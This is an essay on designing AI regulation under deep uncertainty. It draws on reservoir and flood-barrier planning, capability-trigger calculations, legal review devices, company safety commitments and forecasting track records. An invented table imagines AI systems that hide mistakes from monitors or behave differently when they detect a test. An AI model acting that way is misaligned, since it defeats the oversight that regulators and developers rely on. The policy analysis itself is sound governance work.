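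The two methods can select different policies. Suppose acceleration has a 10% chance and the triggers are certain to fail. Building capacity then has an expected cost of 6.6 and licensing an expected cost of 9, but minimax regret still selects licensing. For a government that trusts its 10% estimate, the extra 2.4 is a lot to accept to avoid one bad outcome. It is more reasonable if the government thinks the true probability could easily be 40%.

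### The Colorado River

Water managers have used these ideas in real decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams in the American West, applied closely related methods to the Colorado River's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The river supplies about 40 million people, and the main rules for running the reservoirs expire in 2026.

Scientists expect the river to carry less water, but they do not know how much less or how soon. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, they also disagree about how to assign probabilities to different flows, so the agency did not use probabilities. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two tests. A robustness analysis measures how well each option meets goals across a broad range of river flows, and a vulnerability analysis identifies the flows in which the option is likely to miss those goals.

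The Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) credits Native American tribes, conservation groups and state governments with ideas for three of the options for running the reservoirs. The agency also put a tool online that let anyone design their own option. For the final study, analysts simulated each option with 400 different sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare, whose software they used.

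If the government adopted no new rules, it would cut deliveries to downstream water users by at most 0.6 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Other options allowed cuts of 1.48 million or 3 million. Deeper cuts keep more water in the reservoirs but do more harm to farms and cities.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) concludes that several approaches could balance deliveries against storage if conditions improve. In critically dry futures, however, even large and unprecedented cuts may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs. A search for a robust policy can therefore show that no available option performs acceptably in every future. That result is still useful because water users can learn from it that they may need other supplies or emergency plans.

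Despite the analysis, the seven states that share the river still had no long-term deal after four years of talks. The agency had intended to set rules that would last about 20 years, but it now prefers a ten-year framework with new operating rules about every two years. The framework permits cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, or 40% of the 7.5 million that Arizona, California and Nevada normally receive from Lake Mead.

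Some experts thought the range of futures was too narrow. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports their criticism that some cuts in the January draft were too shallow and that the flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity climate change would bring. If they are right, an option could look robust only because the analysts left out futures in which it fails.

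The Colorado study is good evidence that a large agency can use these methods in a bitter dispute. It cannot yet show that they lead to better results, because nobody has run the reservoirs under the new framework. A World Bank study, *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015), offers some evidence of practical effects. It tested the long-term investment plan of the water utility in Lima, Peru, for reliability under climate and economic uncertainty. Kalra and colleagues, one of whom worked for the utility, report that their own study helped it pay more attention to prices and to reducing demand, and win support from the agencies that regulate it and control its budget.

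### Whether "good enough in many futures" is a sound rule

Lempert and other supporters of Robust Decision Making usually recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is rational.

The main alternative is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate change. He accepts that the evidence does not fix precise probabilities, but he advises governments to "do your best with probabilities and values". A government has to base its decision on something, and making a rough estimate at least requires it to state how much weight it gives to each danger.

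The objection to Broome is that the best policy under one estimate may be terrible under another that fits the evidence equally well. In the invented example, suppose the government trusts the triggers and its best guess is a 60% chance of acceleration. Licensing then has an expected cost of 10.7, compared with 10.9 for building capacity. If the chance is 10% instead, licensing has an expected cost of 9 and building capacity only 4.6. Choosing licensing on the basis of the best guess would therefore save 0.2 if the 60% estimate is right, but add 4.4 if the 10% estimate is.

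Supporters of robust satisficing define a robust policy as one with small regret in many futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no rule for what counts as "small". Decision-makers presumably have to set the limit themselves, and their choice can determine which policy wins. If the government in the example accepts any cost up to 15, licensing is acceptable in all four futures and building capacity in three. If the limit is 20, both are acceptable in all four. If it is 8, waiting and building capacity tie, with each acceptable in three futures, even though waiting costs 40 in the remaining one and building capacity costs 16.

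Counting futures may also implicitly reintroduce probabilities. Choosing the policy that is acceptable in the most futures gives the same answer as treating every future as equally likely and maximising the chance of an acceptable result. The count also depends on how analysts divide the possibilities. With a limit of 15, building capacity is acceptable in three futures out of four. If analysts split "accelerates" into five versions with the same costs, building capacity is acceptable in only three out of eight.

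Supporters could count probability estimates instead of futures, and call a policy robust if its expected result is acceptable on most of the estimates that fit the evidence. But if one of those estimates is correct and the government thinks each is equally likely to be the correct one, it can average them. A government that gives equal weight to a 10% and a 50% chance of acceleration has an overall estimate of 30%, so it could maximise expected value after all.

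One reply is that the evidence may be too thin for any single estimate to be correct, so the weights are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. It also fits poorly with the language of many supporters of the method, who often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Someone who counts futures cannot give this reply, since exactly one future will happen.

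Mogensen and Thorstad give a better argument for asking which policies are acceptable instead of which is best. They compare each probability estimate to a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. This would not happen if people could vote for every policy they found acceptable, because most supporters of one mixture would also approve of the other. Policies are easy to divide into versions, so a good rule should not depend on how many versions someone lists.

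The same reasoning counts against measuring acceptability by regret, because regret depends on which other policies are available. Minimax regret has this weakness too. Suppose someone adds a complete ban on advanced AI to the original table, and it costs 30 in each of the first three futures but only 2 if AI accelerates. The ban's largest regret is 30, so the government would not choose it. But the ban lowers the best available cost under acceleration to 2, which raises the largest regret of building capacity to 14. The largest regret of licensing stays at 10, so the government would now choose licensing.

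Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, such as a maximum acceptable cost. A fixed limit also suits catastrophes better, because if every available policy led to the same disaster, they would all have zero regret. Supporters of using regret say decision-makers want to avoid looking foolish later for having ignored a better option. A fixed limit could also let a government choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad would prevent this by using the limit to remove unacceptable policies and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

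They draw no firm conclusion, partly because a different voting system might work even better. They also note that the methods are too new to have a track record, and the failures of conventional planning don't show that this particular alternative works.

Most of these objections concern the final choice of policy. Someone who prefers expected value can still run a policy through thousands of futures to learn where it fails, and then apply probabilities to the results. Lempert and his colleagues have written that the method's purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs, and that it does not determine the best strategy.

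### Why AI regulators have mostly proposals

Researchers have often recommended this approach for AI, but there is little sign that regulators have used it to choose a rule. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), a typical proposal, argues that regulators face deep uncertainty and need the resources to act early, expand their action when necessary and respond quickly as conditions change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends treating policies as hypotheses to test and revise. Some researchers have begun to simulate the effects of AI policy, as in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026).

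The main obstacle is that nobody has a trusted model linking AI policy to its results. A reservoir model rests on simple accounting, in which next year's storage equals this year's plus inflow, minus releases and evaporation. Engineers can check it against decades of measurements. To estimate what a licensing law would do by 2034, analysts would need to know how developers would respond, how many would move abroad, how much misuse the law would prevent, and how much useful innovation it would delay. They could invent an equation for each of these, but the results would mostly reflect their assumptions.

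Supporters can reply that the method does not need one correct model. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains that exploratory modelling, the technique behind Robust Decision Making, starts from the idea that many models are plausible. Analysts vary the model's structure as well as its inputs and learn from how the conclusions change across many runs, so no single run has to be accurate.

That reply works only if the plausible models agree on something. If each policy does well in some of them and very badly in others, a regulator may know little more after 10,000 runs than before. Several agencies may also adopt the same model and all make the same mistake.

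Regulators could start with narrower questions for which good models exist. A labour ministry, for example, could test its unemployment insurance fund against thousands of combinations of job losses, retraining times and tax revenue. The accounting that connects these factors to the fund's balance is well understood, even though the ministry would not know which combination to expect.

For broader questions, even a small table of rough costs can show which assumption matters most. In the invented example, a government that puts the chance of acceleration between 18% and 57% should build capacity if the triggers will work and start licensing now if they won't. It would therefore learn more from testing the triggers than from refining its forecast.

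## Plans that change when agreed signs appear

A government has to decide where to set its triggers before it can test them. Flood planners have a method for setting triggers. They know that the sea will rise but not how fast, and they need decades to plan and build a large barrier. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier approaches into a plan that changes over time. Planners commit to a few measures now, work out which measures could follow, and agree in advance on what would make them switch.

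### How adaptive pathways work

Most measures eventually stop meeting a plan's objectives. Haasnoot and colleagues call the conditions in which this happens the measure's adaptation tipping point, and the time when those conditions arrive its "sell-by date". A sea wall fails at a particular water level, but its sell-by date comes sooner if the sea rises quickly. Planners simulate many futures to see how much the date varies. A rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40".

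Planners then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show where they can switch to another measure. In one example from the paper, the current policy starts to fail after four years and there are four possible replacements. Measures A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. B fails after about five years. C lasts the century unless one scenario occurs. If A and D are expensive, a planner might reasonably choose C and watch for that scenario.

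Signposts are the indicators that planners watch. A trigger is a signpost value, agreed in advance, at which a stated action or review begins. The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to put in place. Some triggers start a small correction, while others start a reassessment of the whole plan because its main assumptions have failed.

The earlier rule that a named employee must approve serious AI decisions could be the first line on such a map. The rest of this example is invented.

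| Measure | Tipping point | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each decision | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Monitoring or advance testing |
| Monitoring with automatic shut-offs | The AI can hide mistakes from the monitor | Advance testing |
| Independent tests before deployment | The AI behaves differently when it detects a test | Limits on what AI may decide |

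A map also helps planners notice lock-in, where one choice closes off another. Firms that switched to monitoring might dismiss their reviewers, and a few years later nobody would know how to make the decisions without AI. The regulator could require firms to keep some trained reviewers so they could switch back.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method by writing a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. This is good evidence that planners can follow the steps, but it says little about whether the results are better. They accept that nobody can prove the value of a planning method quickly, since a fair test would require running a competing plan in parallel.

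### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used adaptive pathways for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people from tidal flooding, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The agency and its partners published their first plan for the estuary in 2012. It set out several pathways to the end of the century and a procedure for switching between them.

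The agency closes the barrier when it expects a tide to spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close it more often. It has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Before closures reach the limit, the agency plans to raise the upstream walls, which will let it leave the barrier open on more high tides.

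Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists this threshold and two others. Each water level in the table is the height, measured from Britain's standard baseline, that the tide has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

| Signpost | Threshold | Work to finish before then |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier closures | 50 a year | Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m |
| Water level at Southend-on-Sea | 5.24 m | Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
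| Water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the barrier and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m |

The Environment Agency has to finish the work before the water reaches each threshold, so it forecasts when that will happen and works back from that date to decide when to start. If the forecast changes, the deadline moves but the required height of the walls stays the same. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a check of the indicators every five years and a full update of the plan every ten.

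The plan's first full update moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the deadline for choosing how to upgrade or replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency still needs the chosen option to be working by 2070, but it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. For the downstream walls, it raised the planning time from five years to between 10 and 15. The planners had underestimated how long they would need to act, and regulators could easily make the same mistake with AI.

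Keeping options open also has costs. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, there are seven options for the barrier, and four have very similar costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses one, it needs rights to land for all seven, in an estuary where land is in high demand.

The Environment Agency has carried out the plan's reviews and acted on them, which is encouraging. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page shows that the agency added a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026. But it has not yet made the most expensive decision, so nobody knows whether it will do so on time.

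A regulator can copy the structure of the Thames plan but would need more frequent reviews, because AI is also changing much faster than sea level. At Southend the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, or less than two centimetres between five-yearly reviews. If AI time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow about 380-fold in five years, and if they double every four months, about 33,000-fold.

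### Where to set a trigger for AI agents

Suppose a rule must be in force before AI agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or 167 hours, with 50% success. The signpost is the 50% time horizon. It will keep growing while officials prepare the rule, so they have to start when it reaches:

Trigger = 167 / 2^(L/D)

Here L is the lead time and D is the doubling time, both in months. If the rule takes 24 months and the horizon doubles every four, the horizon will double six times before the rule takes effect. That multiplies it by 64, so officials must start when it reaches 167/64 hours, or about 2.6 hours.

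| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every four months | Trigger if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 3 months | 99 hours | 124 hours |

Both triggers for the 24-month rule have already been met. On METR's figures, GPT-5's time horizon had passed 2.6 hours by August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's passed 15.5 hours in April 2026. If officials began the rule today, they would finish in December 2028. Even on the slower trend, the horizon would reach a work month several months before then.

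A regulator could act much later if it had a standby power, a law passed in advance that lets it impose a rule quickly when a stated condition occurs. If using the power took three months, the trigger would be 99 hours on the faster trend, in which the horizon doubles every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, so on that trend the horizon would be about 68 hours now and would reach 99 in February 2027. If the horizon has instead doubled every seven months, it is only about 32 hours now.

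These calculations assume that the regulator learns about new models immediately. If outsiders measure a model three months after its developer finishes training it, the lead time is really six months, and the trigger on the faster trend falls to 59 hours, so the regulator would already be late. Such a delay is realistic, since Anthropic's staff were using models this autumn that the public did not have.

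A regulator should also check that somebody can measure a trigger before choosing it. The tests METR was using in May could not reliably show whether a model had reached 99 hours, though its harder tests from November may help.

The law would also have to specify the tasks, the success rate and who does the testing. For software tasks that are easy to check, agents may already be past the 167-hour mark. If the rule matters only once agents succeed 80% of the time, there could be more time, because the best 80% horizon in May was 3.1 hours. On the slower trend, it would not reach 15.5 hours until late summer 2027. On the faster trend, the 24-month rule would be late even at 80%, because the 3.1-hour horizon is already above 2.6 hours.

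Using the wrong doubling time can make a rule arrive too late or too early. Suppose officials assume the horizon doubles every seven months and wait until it reaches 15.5 hours to start work on the rule, but it actually doubles every four months. Agents will reach month-long tasks after about 14 months, and the rule will arrive ten months late. If officials assume four months and start at 2.6 hours, but the horizon doubles every seven, the rule will be in force 18 months before they need it. They can reduce both errors by recalculating the trigger whenever somebody publishes a new measurement, much as the Environment Agency recalculates its deadlines.

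### Legal devices for changing course

A trigger has no effect unless the law allows someone to act on it. Legislatures have four common ways to let a rule change.

**Review clauses** require someone to re-examine a law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. The legislature can ignore a good recommendation. Reviews can also be too far apart, since the time horizon would double between seven and twelve times in four years.

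**Expiry dates**, or sunset clauses, end a law unless the legislature renews it. Utah's 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. An expiry date suits a rule that might prove unnecessary. It is riskier for a rule against a growing danger, because a divided legislature may fail to renew it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004.

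**Delegated powers** let an agency change details without a new law. The Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act, or change the amount of training compute above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council have three months to object and can extend that to six. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Banning a new practice still requires ordinary legislation.

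**Standby powers** are the closest match to a trigger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The condition for using this power is the Commission's judgement about a model rather than a numerical threshold. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the power by staying just below a threshold, but it also leaves more room for both sides to dispute whether the condition has been met.

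Lawmakers sometimes prefer fixed dates to triggers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amended law instead moved the duties to those two dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they stay the same if AI improves faster than expected.

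A standby power also takes time to create. If the law behind it needs 24 months, officials have to start as early as they would for an ordinary rule. But an unused power costs companies very little, so legislators can pass the law long before they agree that the danger is real.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have a version of this idea. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes commitments that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the company delays deployment or development. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get such help from it.

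These commitments are attractive because people can accept them without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because the second person expects never to have to act on it. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, one of the first companies to publish such a policy.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyber capabilities at the Critical level, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

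OpenAI first treated a new model as High for cyber capabilities in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model for cyber. The rollout began two days later. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

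The commitment led OpenAI to interrupt its work and restrict a product it could have sold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its own safeguards were good enough. The step from High to Critical took only about seven months. If a regulator had waited for the High designation before starting a rule that takes 24 months to complete, the rule would have come about 17 months too late for Critical.

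Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind capabilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped the pledge before it could be fully tested, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies may take the lead. But every company can make the same argument whenever a pause becomes expensive, which is when the pledge matters.

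Anthropic still pauses some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting outside cyber evaluations and suspending some higher-risk training for several weeks. But the company made these decisions at the time, so regulators had no way to predict them and plan around them.

A law could fix part of the problem. It would bind every competitor in the same country, so a careful company would lose less by obeying. The law could have outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and a company could not rewrite the commitment on its own. Competition from foreign developers would still be a problem, as it is for the company policies.

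### Which policies need a trigger

Some measures are worth starting whatever the forecast. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on when very capable AI arrives, and by what evidence should prompt it.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, model evaluation, tracking of trends, international forums | Now | They help whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 |
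| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously | They take years to mature, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Safety and security rules | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | The danger can exist before the product is on sale |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure the effects and adjust |

This sorting helps a government avoid paying for everything at once. For instance, a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes a fairly long timeline. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly so that they know when to revisit them.

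Waiting for a company to demonstrate the capability, as in the third row, makes sense only if the security rule is ready and the regulator already has access to unreleased models. If officials start writing the rule only after the demonstration, it will be late by however long it takes to prepare. Sarma and colleagues call for access to unreleased models and advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines for security.

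Better unemployment insurance and larger retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. A government can wait for evidence before paying out more money, but it needs to have built the system by then.

### What regulators could watch

Sarma and colleagues also suggest five groups of indicators and match each one to a disagreement between forecasters.

| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on |
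|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Tests that models cannot pass by memorising | Do current methods have a ceiling? |
| AI research | Share of research tasks that AI largely automates | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economy | Productivity and depth of adoption | How soon do effects follow capability? |
| Computing | Cost of training runs and whether results still improve | Are larger models reaching diminishing returns? |
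| Security | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities | Can AI carry out an attack as well as describe one? |

The indicators can quickly become outdated. In early 2026, the RAND review placed leading models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and Epoch AI had declared that tier saturated. The review also found that models had limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations alone, but this assessment looks out of date after Astra's Critical designation. A law that names a particular test should therefore let an agency replace that test.

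One of the review's triggers for reassessing long timelines is that AI largely automates more than half of AI research. The nearest public figure is Anthropic's 26% for the work Claude led in August, but leading work under supervision is not the same as automating it. A regulator would need to define the trigger precisely before the percentage got close to 50.

### Whether automatic tripwires work

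Sarma and colleagues want triggers to start a reassessment, but doubt that they should start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that people need to know the circumstances before choosing a response.

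Xavier (2026) takes the opposite view in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, arguing that governments should write "if-then" triggers in advance so that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension "activate automatically". Xavier also recommends that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months. The paper does not test this framework empirically, so it provides no evidence that automatic triggers work.

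The history in the RAND review is weak evidence against Xavier's proposal. No law required anyone to act when AI passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction is unsurprising. If anything, it suggests that a trigger with no binding consequence is easy to ignore. The objection about circumstances is stronger, because a model might pass a hacking test only after its developer trained it on similar questions, and an automatic ban would then punish the developer for a danger that did not exist.

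Requiring several indicators to agree would reduce such mistakes. Suppose a regulator has three independent tests that each detect a real danger 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time. If it acts when at least two tests are positive, it detects about 90% of real dangers and has a false alarm about 10% of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because the tests may depend on the same company's data or share the same flaw.

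The right amount of automation also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A trigger could automatically require a developer to report to the regulator, admit outside evaluators and tighten its security, since these steps are a fairly small burden and easy to reverse. For a stronger measure, such as suspending a model, the law could require action after 30 days unless a named official decides that the circumstances justify cancelling it and publishes the reasons. Those 30 days would add to the lead time, so the trigger would have to be lower. With a four-month doubling time, extending a standby power's lead time from three months to four lowers the trigger from 99 hours to about 84.

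## How well anyone has forecast AI so far

Every trigger in these examples depends on a doubling time, which officials have to forecast. Much of the disagreement between the three views is also about how far officials can trust such forecasts.

### Ten-year technology forecasts in general

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could use (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a chess computer or something far more capable. Others were precise enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion.

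Even precise forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, but not for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. It is also hard to tell whether a good score reflects skill or easy questions. A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find its model of guessing convincing.

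Forecasts about computing may have done better. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book that Muehlhauser (2017) calls one of the most famous works of professional futurism. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges thought fewer than half of the 100 had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. He attributed that success to the steady fall in the cost of computing. The result is mildly encouraging for extrapolations of computing power, but less so for predictions of what AI will do with it.

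Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems, because he asked precise questions and collected probabilities. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the result. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Some things are evidently easier to forecast over decades than others, and nobody knows whether AI is one of the easier ones.

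### Early dates for human-level AI

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined 95 similar predictions and, as Sarma and colleagues report, could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. The sample is small and most of the predictions were informal. These findings are a good reason to distrust a date that an expert gives without explanation, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast based on measured trends.

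Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, was a more systematic forecast. She used estimates of the human brain's computing power to work out how much computation it might take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median forecast was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and analysts who put newer data into models of this kind get about 2030.

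Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. If the amount of computation a developer can afford doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by ten years, and a millionfold error moves it by twenty. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated the model. Within two years, Cotra's date moved by ten years, the whole period for which a regulator is trying to plan, though the revisions don't prove that 2050 was wrong.

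### Surveys and crowd forecasts

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was one of a series that asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table shows the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

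The date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Training compute grew about fourfold a year throughout. Many respondents may therefore have been reacting to products they had seen rather than to the trends behind them.

AGI forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. The community's median date was about 2070 in 2020. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, according to a review by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Sarma and colleagues reported a median of about 2033 in early 2026, and Metaculus's question list showed October 2032 in July of that year. Metaculus needs a definition of AGI that someone can check, so its standard is lower than in many surveys. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also moved his date later, from about 2027 to about 2030, before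 moving it earlier again in 2026.

Estimates that move both earlier and later over time are a fairly good sign, because forecasters who expect next year's estimate to be earlier should already have moved this year's.

### Predictions that people have been able to check

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some shorter forecasts have come due. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

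| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. However, all four results came from rapid improvement in the same kind of model, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate surprises. The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

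Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the recent trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a regulator should have a good reason before preferring an expert's judgement to a trend, at least when forecasting three years ahead.

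Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, found a similar error in a contest he ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13%, but it reached 50%. Machine-learning researchers made better predictions in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

People who expected the fastest progress have made the opposite mistake and overestimated its pace. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At two-thirds of the pace, that would happen in early 2028. The group graded its own predictions, but the result is fairly credible because it was unfavorable to the group.

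Some company leaders were further off. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but on any ordinary reading it did not. A month later, Dario Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline is still a year away.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

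The largest continuing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute plans to survey the panel every month for three years and compare the answers with what happens. At the launch, it listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey; 277 experts completed the second one, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

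The median expert in the first three surveys expected AI use to grow several-fold by 2030.

| Measure (United States) | Starting value | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% in 2030 |
| Rideshare trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% in 2030 |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 |
| Electricity that AI uses | about 1% | 7% in 2030, 12% in 2040 |

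Experts expected white-collar employment to grow more slowly by 2030, but they did not expect mass unemployment. Their median forecast was growth of 2%, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. On average, they gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car by 2040. In spring 2026, the average was 70%.

Experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on individual questions showed a statistically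 significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. A minister therefore can't resolve the disagreement by consulting economists instead of computer scientists.

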